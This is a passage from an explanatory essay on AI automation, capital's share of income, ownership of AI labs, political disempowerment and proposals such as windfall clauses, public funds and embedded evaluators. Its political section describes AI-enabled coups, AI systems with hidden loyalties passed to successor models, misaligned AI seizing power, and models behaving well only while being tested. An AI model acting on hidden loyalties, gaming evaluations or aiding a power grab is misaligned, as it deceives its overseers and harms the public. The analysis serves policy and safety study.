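| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 87% | 21 | 4.6 | 46 |

Workers earn more in the bottom row than in the top row, even though they receive a much smaller share of income in the bottom row and almost all of it in the top. A forecast that labour's share will fall therefore does not imply that wages will fall.

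Trammell and Patel accept that *σ* has been low. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), however, describes the question of whether *σ* exceeds 1 as contested and warns that *σ* may not be stable. The old estimates are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they describe machines that need operators, so they are poor evidence about machines that could run a factory alone.

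### From capital's share to its owners

If everyone owned the same amount of capital, everyone would receive the same income from it, however large a share of total income it became. But ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

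The kind of wealth people own also matters. Homes make up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or electricity. Company shares would probably gain much more value. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorer half own 1%.

We can combine these figures with the example above. Suppose everyone earns the same wage and people own capital in the same proportions as they own stock. When capital's share rises from 40% to 87%, the poorer half's share of income falls from 30% to 7%, and the richest 1%'s share rises from 22% to 47%. But total income also rises 21-fold, so the poorer half receive about five times as much income as before. Whether this outcome is bad depends on whether one objects to the gap itself or to the power that comes with it. In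 *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi would accept such a gap if everyone were rich and politics were stable, but Patel would not.

Trammell and Patel expect the income gap to keep widening. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some families save more or earn higher returns, their lead compounds. If one fortune grows at 10% a year and another at 8%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 2.5 every 50 years, and returns would not fall for lack of workers.

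The rich may also have access to better investments. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that would lose value if the firm explained it. What a model has learned from its customers' work would be this kind of asset. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could make such firms easier to value, or help small savers pool their money.

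### Does the share have to reach 100%?

One reply is that some work will stay scarce. If people still wanted human nurses or musicians when manufactured goods were nearly free, they would spend more of their money on them, and labour's share of income might even rise. Trammell and Patel agree that this would happen if AI fell short of full automation. They think this effect would stop once machines offered alternatives customers found acceptable, even if people still did some of the work.

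The reply also fails if automation keeps spreading. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share approaches 100% even when one task is a poor substitute for another, because machines take over more and more tasks. Scarce tasks can protect labour's share permanently only if machines can never do some of them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly concludes that labour's share would collapse only if AI could eventually automate all jobs.

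A stronger objection is that the return on capital may fall as capital accumulates. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but argues that a rising share need not reach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly, the share reaches 100% only if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow that way only if its return always covers depreciation plus what savers require for delaying consumption.

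In the example with *σ* at 2, if capital initially earns 15% a year before depreciation, the return falls towards a floor of 6% as capital accumulates. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want another 3%, savers stop adding capital when the return reaches 8%. By then capital per worker has risen about 20-fold and capital's share of income is 75%.

Better technology might triple these returns. The return on capital would then never fall below 18%, and if the required return stayed at 8%, capital would grow forever. But fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht considers a 30% annual loss of value plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware, which would raise the required return to 33%. Capital would then stop accumulating when its share of income reached about 55%. This is a good reason to doubt that the share must approach 100%, though with today's ownership,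 a share of 55% or 75% would still mean much more inequality than now.

Competition could also pass gains to consumers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain that innovators keep large profits when others cannot enter their market, and recommend stronger competition policy and shorter patents. Open-weight models already put some pressure on AI prices. But lower prices help people roughly in proportion to what they can spend, so they do little for someone who has lost a wage and owns nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that spending programmes funded by taxes on innovators' profits might do more for low-skilled workers. They also mention giving workers shares in companies, which would address ownership directly.

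Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property. thezvi argues that AIs would manage investments better than people and, if the law let them own capital, would end up with most of it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that capable still obeying human owners under the property laws of 2025. These objections make a forecast about the heirs of today's rich much less certain, though they don't weaken the economics.

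### Workers and poorer countries

Korinek and Stiglitz model machines that replace people perfectly by writing output as *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *H* is human labour, *M* is machine labour and *K* is the ordinary capital that both use. Adding machine labour lowers wages at first, and the owners of ordinary capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If capital gets 40% of income, *σ* is 1, and robots double the supply of labour, wages fall by 24%. The higher return on capital then attracts investment. Once ordinary capital has also doubled, wages return to their original level, but human workers receive 30% of total income instead of 60%. With enough robots, their share approaches zero, even though their wages are no lower than before.

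Land could change this, because nobody can build more of it. If production needs land, landowners eventually collect all the gains and real wages fall. Workers can also lose if only housing is scarce, since rich owners may outbid them for homes near city centres. Governments could tax land without reducing its supply, and Korinek and Stiglitz think the revenue could leave everyone better off.

Compensation is much harder when the winners and losers live in different countries. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz consider a country that owns little capital and exports goods made with cheap labour, such as textiles, to pay for food. Output is *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is capital's share of income, which a new machine raises. Firms adopt the machine once the world's capital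 per worker exceeds 1 in the model's units, but wages then fall unless capital per worker is above e^(1/(1 − *α*)).

With *α* at 40%, that threshold is 5.3. If capital per worker is 2, a machine that raises *α* by one percentage point increases world output by 0.7% but cuts wages by 1%, and the exporting country becomes poorer. Over time, extra investment can reverse the loss, unless land or another resource that nobody can produce limits growth.

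Trammell and Patel conclude that in a fully automated world, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years by importing equipment and know-how for workers who had too little of both, but full automation would mean production no longer needs those workers. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries.

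### A tax on capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a worldwide tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth, and especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. The tax has to be worldwide because capital can move to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to whichever of two countries has lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this happens within a year. A land tax avoids this problem because land cannot move, but a tax on natural resources could not raise more than the resources earn.

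After the economist Tom Holden objected, Trammell and Patel added that governments could equalise what people spend by taxing consumption instead of capital. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving. But it would not prevent a few people from eventually owning nearly all the capital, so Trammell and Patel still want to tax capital.

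Albrecht argues that while wages still matter, workers would bear much of a capital tax. In the example where accumulation stopped at a return of 8%, savers insisted on earning 3% after depreciation. If the government takes a quarter of what they earn, capital has to yield 4% after depreciation to leave them with 3%, so accumulation stops at 9%. Capital per worker then rises only 9-fold, and wages end up 25% lower than without the tax. Giving workers all the revenue would make up only two thirds of the loss.

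That case is extreme because it assumes that savers will not accept even a slightly lower return. Korinek and Stiglitz find that a capital tax can compensate workers as long as the supply of capital does not respond too strongly. A fully automated economy would also have few wages left for the tax to reduce. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth more than it does today, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest for the decades before full automation, when a heavy tax could reduce wages that most people still live on.

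### Who owns the leading AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The table combines the holdings reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| Owner | Share of the company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | none |
| Google | 13.4% | none |
| The seven founders | 12.6% | 50.1% |
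| All other shareholders | about 59% | at most 49.9% |

*What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders hold their majority of votes through one special share, while a trust picks the board. So Amazon and Google have large claims on the profits but no vote. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion the day after the listing, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but these promises are not legally binding.

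Cloud companies, as well as shareholders, have a claim on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee. Trammell and Patel note that the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of the things it is used with, and Anthropic's contracts suggest that the owners of chips and data centres may profit from AI in the same way.

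OpenAI is still a private company. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The Japanese investor SoftBank owns about 13% of the company, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). In August, Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) put Microsoft's stake at 27% and the stake of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, at 26%. Later share sales may have reduced those two stakes.

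Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations, especially those that spend slowly. A foundation's wealth can benefit people who own no shares only when the foundation spends it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.02% of the value of its year-end holdings.

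When Trammell and Patel wrote the essay, ordinary savers could not buy shares in xAI, the maker of Grok. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, has since listed, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The public can therefore own more of the AI industry than the essay implied. But investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth about $1.1 trillion after listing. Part of the rise came from new investment, but most of the growth happened before the public could buy shares.

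### Profits and jobs so far

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Google's parent, Alphabet, has recorded an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its own stake in Anthropic. These gains reflect how much investors expect AI to earn, but they do not count towards capital's share of income, which is the portion of income from production that goes to owners rather than workers.

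Capital's share of income has risen recently, to as much as 44% in American businesses outside farming, though across the whole economy it is lower and has changed less. The rise may have causes other than AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise reflects housing and firms' power to charge high prices. Korinek and Stiglitz add that weaker unions, changes in labour law and globalisation helped reduce American workers' share long before current AI systems existed.

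Job losses or gains today would be weak evidence about full automation. Most jobs involve several tasks, and software that takes over one of them can raise or lower demand for people who do the rest. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a doctor who uses software to make a diagnosis but still explains it to the patient. Unemployment can also rise for years while displaced workers learn new skills, even if enough jobs eventually appear.

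A more relevant sign would be machines producing more machines with very little labour. Growth should then speed up as technology improves, instead of staying fairly steady as it has for centuries in the most advanced economies. In Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating.

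## Political power when rulers need fewer people

Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would need governments willing to impose it on the richest people in the world. Governments have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff the ministries and carry out orders. If AI did that work, voters might lose political influence along with their wages.

### Why coups need accomplices

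*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), starts from the observation that seizing and holding power has always taken many cooperating people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order, warn others or work slowly.

An illegal order is more likely to fail if it needs more people to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 100 officers, each officer has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If the officers decide independently, the order has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding, or about 0.6%. With ten officers, the chance is about 60%. Real officers influence one another, so 100 of them offer less protection than the calculation suggests. Copies of one AI model would offer even less protection, because copies that received the same order would probably all obey or all refuse.

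The first of the report's three risk factors is AI workers loyal to one leader. A president or chief executive might replace staff, who have consciences and legal duties, with systems that put the leader's instructions above the law. This would be most dangerous in the armed forces. After taking power this way, a ruler could replace even the original supporters, and then nobody's defection would matter.

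The second is hidden loyalties, where an AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly favouring one person. If AI models build their successors, a few compromised models could pass the loyalty on to every later generation. Patel worried about malicious users, but here the person responsible could be someone who runs the company.

The third is exclusive access to decisive abilities, such as strategic planning or cyberattack. The few people who run the leading AI companies could keep the strongest model to themselves. Anthropic had good defensive reasons for restricting Mythos, but someone planning to seize power could give the same reasons for restricting a model.

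Only the third factor requires a large lead over competitors, and faster learning might create that lead. A loyal AI workforce just has to be good enough to replace officials, so it could serve a leader even if every other country had the same technology. Pooled learning would still help the leader. Experienced civil servants are hard to dismiss because they know how their ministry works, but AI copies that had worked in every office and pooled what they learned would know it too.

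Plotters would also risk losing control of the AI. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that they would have to trust the AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but everyone else would lose power whether the plotter or the AI took control. A human coup is therefore most likely to succeed if developers learn to make AI reliably obedient.

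### Losing influence without a coup

Drago and Laine (2025) describe a slower route in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. If it taxes earnings at 30%, it gets $15,000 back. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back only $3,000 and no longer has a financial reason to pay for schooling, though voters can still demand it.

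The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and other large firms reached shares like those of oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

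Their own examples show that revenue alone does not determine how people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival. On that view, some autocrats provide hospitals because they fear what would happen if they didn't. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear, and so less reason to provide hospitals.

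*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments and markets without anyone trying to take it. People use some of that influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper attributes more of it to the fact that economies and states cannot run without them. The influence that comes from being needed would shrink as companies replaced staff with AI to compete and armies automated to keep up with rivals.

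Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could look like success for years, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

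In the first two accounts somebody ends up in charge, either a plotter or the owners of AI, but in this one even the owners may lose control because AI systems make too many decisions too quickly for them to follow. Checks on a few powerful leaders could prevent a coup, but they would not stop thousands of companies from each replacing their staff for ordinary commercial reasons. Gradual automation could also make a coup easier, since a country that had already automated its police would have fewer people left to refuse an order.

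### What oil did to democracy

States that live on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test of the slow route, and political scientists have studied them for decades. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner call Michael Ross's 2001 study of the question a landmark.

Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He gave each a score from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was, and tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted its score five years later. He took account of each country's income, earlier score, other mineral exports, Muslim population and OECD membership. His results can be simplified to

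democracy score = −0.0346 × oil exports (% of GDP) + 0.922 × ln(income per person) + other factors

If a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each, the average in the study, began to export $10 billion of oil a year, oil would become 22.5% of its GDP. That would lower its score by 0.78 points. Income would rise by 29%, which would add back 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. If income had started at $8,000, the loss would have been only 0.16. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 lost 1.5 points because of it.

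Some of Ross's other results are directly relevant to AI. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people than oil does, did not make countries less democratic. Governments that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced oil's estimated effect by 17%. But the benefit of taxation disappeared within two or three years. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces, though Ross found no evidence that they had more soldiers.

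Comparing countries with one another makes it hard to isolate the effect of oil, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many other ways and a study cannot allow for all of them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, so that Venezuela, for example, was in effect compared with its own past. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, eight tended to be less democratic when resource income was higher, 19 tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

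Haber and Menaldo's main statistical model covered 163 countries and gave each its own baseline. Oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. An extra $1,000 per person would eventually raise a country's democracy score by about 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They concluded that there was no resource curse. There had been some sign of this in Ross's own data, where oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he gave every country its own baseline.

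Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*. They used Haber and Menaldo's data but looked separately at the years after 1980. This table gives the chance that a country became a democracy in any one year.

| Period | Oil income below $100 per person | Above $100 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a country's chance of becoming a democracy. At the rates after 1980, a country without much oil had a 56% chance of becoming one over 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer. Haber and Menaldo saw that many oil states became more democratic over time but missed that other countries were democratizing much faster.

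Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the oil profits from poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Andersen and Ross think this money helped autocrats resist the spread of democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they cannot prove it. The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores among authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

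Smith and Waldner doubt that even this is a general pattern. They attribute it overwhelmingly to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of the smallest might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so it is misleading to count them as proof that oil preserves autocracy. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democracies, as did Indonesia, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive. Ross's 2001 results partly support this view, since allowing for the Arabian Peninsula cut oil's effect by about 60%, but the rest remained statistically significant.

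The evidence for a curse is therefore much weaker than the phrase suggests. There is evidence that oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but little evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

### How far AI resembles oil

Like oil, advanced AI takes a great deal of capital to develop, belongs to a few companies and can earn large sums with few workers. AI profits now go mainly to companies and their shareholders, much as oil profits did before the 1970s. On Andersen and Ross's account, the political danger would grow if governments captured that income. Taxing or nationalising AI companies to protect the public could replace people's lost wages, but it would also make the government less dependent on its citizens. Norway has remained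 a democracy with a large resource income, though its government gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources.

Oil is also easier for a government to control than AI, because it lies under the country's own land. An AI company can move its headquarters or build its next data centre abroad, which gives it more bargaining power over taxes. The owners of AI might then gain power while the government loses it, which is a different problem from the one Ross studied.

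AI companies also differ from oil states in who their customers are. An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor. Many of the businesses that buy AI today sell to people who live on wages, so mass unemployment would hurt AI companies' sales. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade energy, land and computing power with one another. That seems possible in a fully automated economy, but until then AI companies have some reason to care whether people can afford things.

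In other ways the comparison makes AI look safer than it is. Oil gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy because it runs out, and AI does not run out. Rulers also have to spend oil money on human soldiers and officials. The Shah of Iran had a large oil income and still lost power in the revolution of 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he ruled without an alliance with any independent social class. A ruler with automated police and ministries might not need such an alliance.

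The effect of AI on political power also depends on how rich and democratic a country already is. An authoritarian government that gained a large income from AI would resemble the cases in which oil seems to have done the most harm. For a rich democracy, which would not resemble those cases, the argument has to rest on AI's ability to replace people in government and the armed forces, which oil cannot do.

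### What could prevent it

Competition is the main protection against exclusive access. Open-weight models trail the best released models by months, and several American companies have models of similar ability, so no group has a monopoly on advanced AI today. But competition does less to protect people from their own government. A French citizen whose government used AI to suppress protest would gain little from an equally good model in China. Rivalry can also speed up the replacement of people. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more of their defence and administration to AI for fear of falling behind other countries.

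Democracies also have constitutions, courts and soldiers with a duty to refuse illegal orders. These protections are strong while people carry out the orders, because a president who tried to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of them to cooperate. Automation would gradually weaken these protections, and how much would depend on what the new systems obeyed. A system that checked every order against the law might be safer than a frightened conscript, but one that obeyed only the president would be far more dangerous.

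Adoption may also be slow. Drago and Laine list regulation, sceptical managers, high costs, unions and weak competition among the things that could delay it. They expect most companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone. If so, people would see the change coming while they still paid most of the taxes and governments still needed their work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related objection that such accounts assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because a war, a financial crisis or a political backlash might interrupt AI development long before people became unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues consider a backlash, but they expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of their profits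 on influencing politicians and public opinion. Their argument is stronger if companies gain influence faster than voters notice their own loss of it, but nobody has measured how fast either happens.

AI could also help citizens organise. It could explain a complicated bill, search public accounts for corruption or help thousands of strangers agree on a list of demands. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that serves individual users, mainly so that people keep a role in the economy, but it could also help them politically. Governments could use the same technology to predict protests and stop them early, so it matters a lot who controls the tools citizens use. A company can withdraw a chatbot or hand over its records, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. That model will probably be weaker than the government's.

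Better organisation would not restore all the power that workers have now. A general strike can force a government to negotiate because it stops trains and closes factories. If machines ran both, strikers would have to rely on persuasion and votes.

The remaining protection is the AI itself, since developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup. If one copy of a model refused an order, the identical copies in every other ministry would probably refuse it too, which would be a much greater obstacle than one officer's refusal. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model until it obeys. Tests may also miss a hidden loyalty, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

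Training models to refuse therefore protects the public better against customers and junior officials than against the heads of AI companies or a government that had taken control of one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about this second group. Refusals would restrain it only if someone outside its control could check how the company had trained its models and who could change them.

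## Proposals to spread control: a windfall pledge, a public fund and outside inspectors

Inspectors placed inside an AI company could keep its leaders from secretly retraining its models. Two other proposals would leave companies in charge of their models but share out the money. Under a windfall pledge, companies would promise to give away very large profits. A public fund would own shares in the companies and pay everyone a dividend. None of the three proposals would give the public access to the strongest models.

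### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits. The amount a company owes depends on its profit as a share of the world's total output, and it rises in steps like an income tax:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
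|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion in a year. It keeps all of the first $120 billion, gives away 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, and gives away 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion. It gives away $371 billion in total, which is 12% of the profit and about $45 for every person alive. A company that earned $500 billion would owe only $3.8 billion.

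The steps apply to each company separately. If three companies earned $1 trillion each, they would owe $26 billion between them, a fourteenth of what one company would owe on the same total profit. So the clause raises a lot of money only if a single company dominates. That makes sense if competition makes companies pass the gains on to customers, but not if three companies all keep their prices high.

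A company might sign because the promise costs little as long as huge profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost of signing at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Discounting at exactly 10% a year gives roughly $1 billion, which a large company could still afford. In return the company gets goodwill, and perhaps some protection against drastic political action if AI puts many people out of work.

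The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors have to act in the company's interest, and courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and were worth over $5.3 billion when he exercised them. But this argument gets weaker as AI companies grow and a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises 20-fold, and shareholders have a better case for objecting.

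Enforcement would be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and companies that refuse to pay, and they accept that good drafting would solve only some of this. They also concede that taxes might be better overall. The clause's advantages over a tax are that it needs the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority, and that it can send money abroad, which matters for poor countries that own little of the AI industry. *Democratising AI* (2023) also favours sharing profits across borders, and argues that they should be shared because AI models draw on centuries of human work.

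No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in 2025, it replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares. A promise that a company can rewrite is most at risk when it begins to cost investors large sums, so a windfall pledge would need an outside party with the right to sue.

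### A public fund

A fund that already owns shares does not depend on a company keeping its promise. Alaska has had such a fund since 1976, when its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money, and the legislature may spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, who has lived there for a full calendar year and intends to stay.

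Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. A formula in state law tied the payment to the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents got $1,022 each. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

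These disputes are over roughly $4 billion a year, since the state can withdraw about 5% of the $80 billion fund annually. Divided among 600,000 people, that would be over $6,500 each. A $1,000 dividend therefore leaves most of the money for the government, in a state with no income tax. Even so, the dividend has lasted more than forty years, probably because every voter notices when it shrinks.

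Critics of such payments worry that people would stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people choose to work less, while the money people spend in local shops and restaurants creates jobs for others. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in industries that sell to other places, which fits this explanation.

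This is good evidence about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it is little evidence about a payment large enough to live on. If AI did most of the work, the effect on employment would hardly matter. The harder problem would be the size of the fund. To pay 270 million American adults $20,000 each a year, a fund that paid out 5% annually would need $108 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025.

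Alaska also had an easier start, because the state owned the land with the oil under it. AI companies already have owners, so a government would have to buy the shares or take them as tax. Sam Altman proposed a tax in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and a similar tax on private land would bring in cash. All adult citizens would receive both shares and cash.

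At Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion after its listing, the levy would raise $27.5 billion in the first year, or about $100 per American adult. After ten years the public would own about 22% of the company, if nobody sold. The public would get a real share of the income but little control over how the company's AI was used, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. A fund with votes could influence what the company did, but that influence would belong to whoever ran the fund, which in most countries would be the government.

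### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

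Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. They have company computers and desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of the arrangements are easy to compare:

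| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models with their reasoning, and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Sensitive information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

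Both companies gave up some control over what assessors publish. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described a system in which the company reviewed and approved its assessors' publications. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list every access request that OpenAI declines. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

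Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI still gives outside evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities for the study. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than inspection.

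The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because those can be the strongest models a company has. Transluce will examine at least one such model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings, but the public will not.

METR has shown that an inspector can publicly disagree with the company it reviews. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic could not veto that finding.

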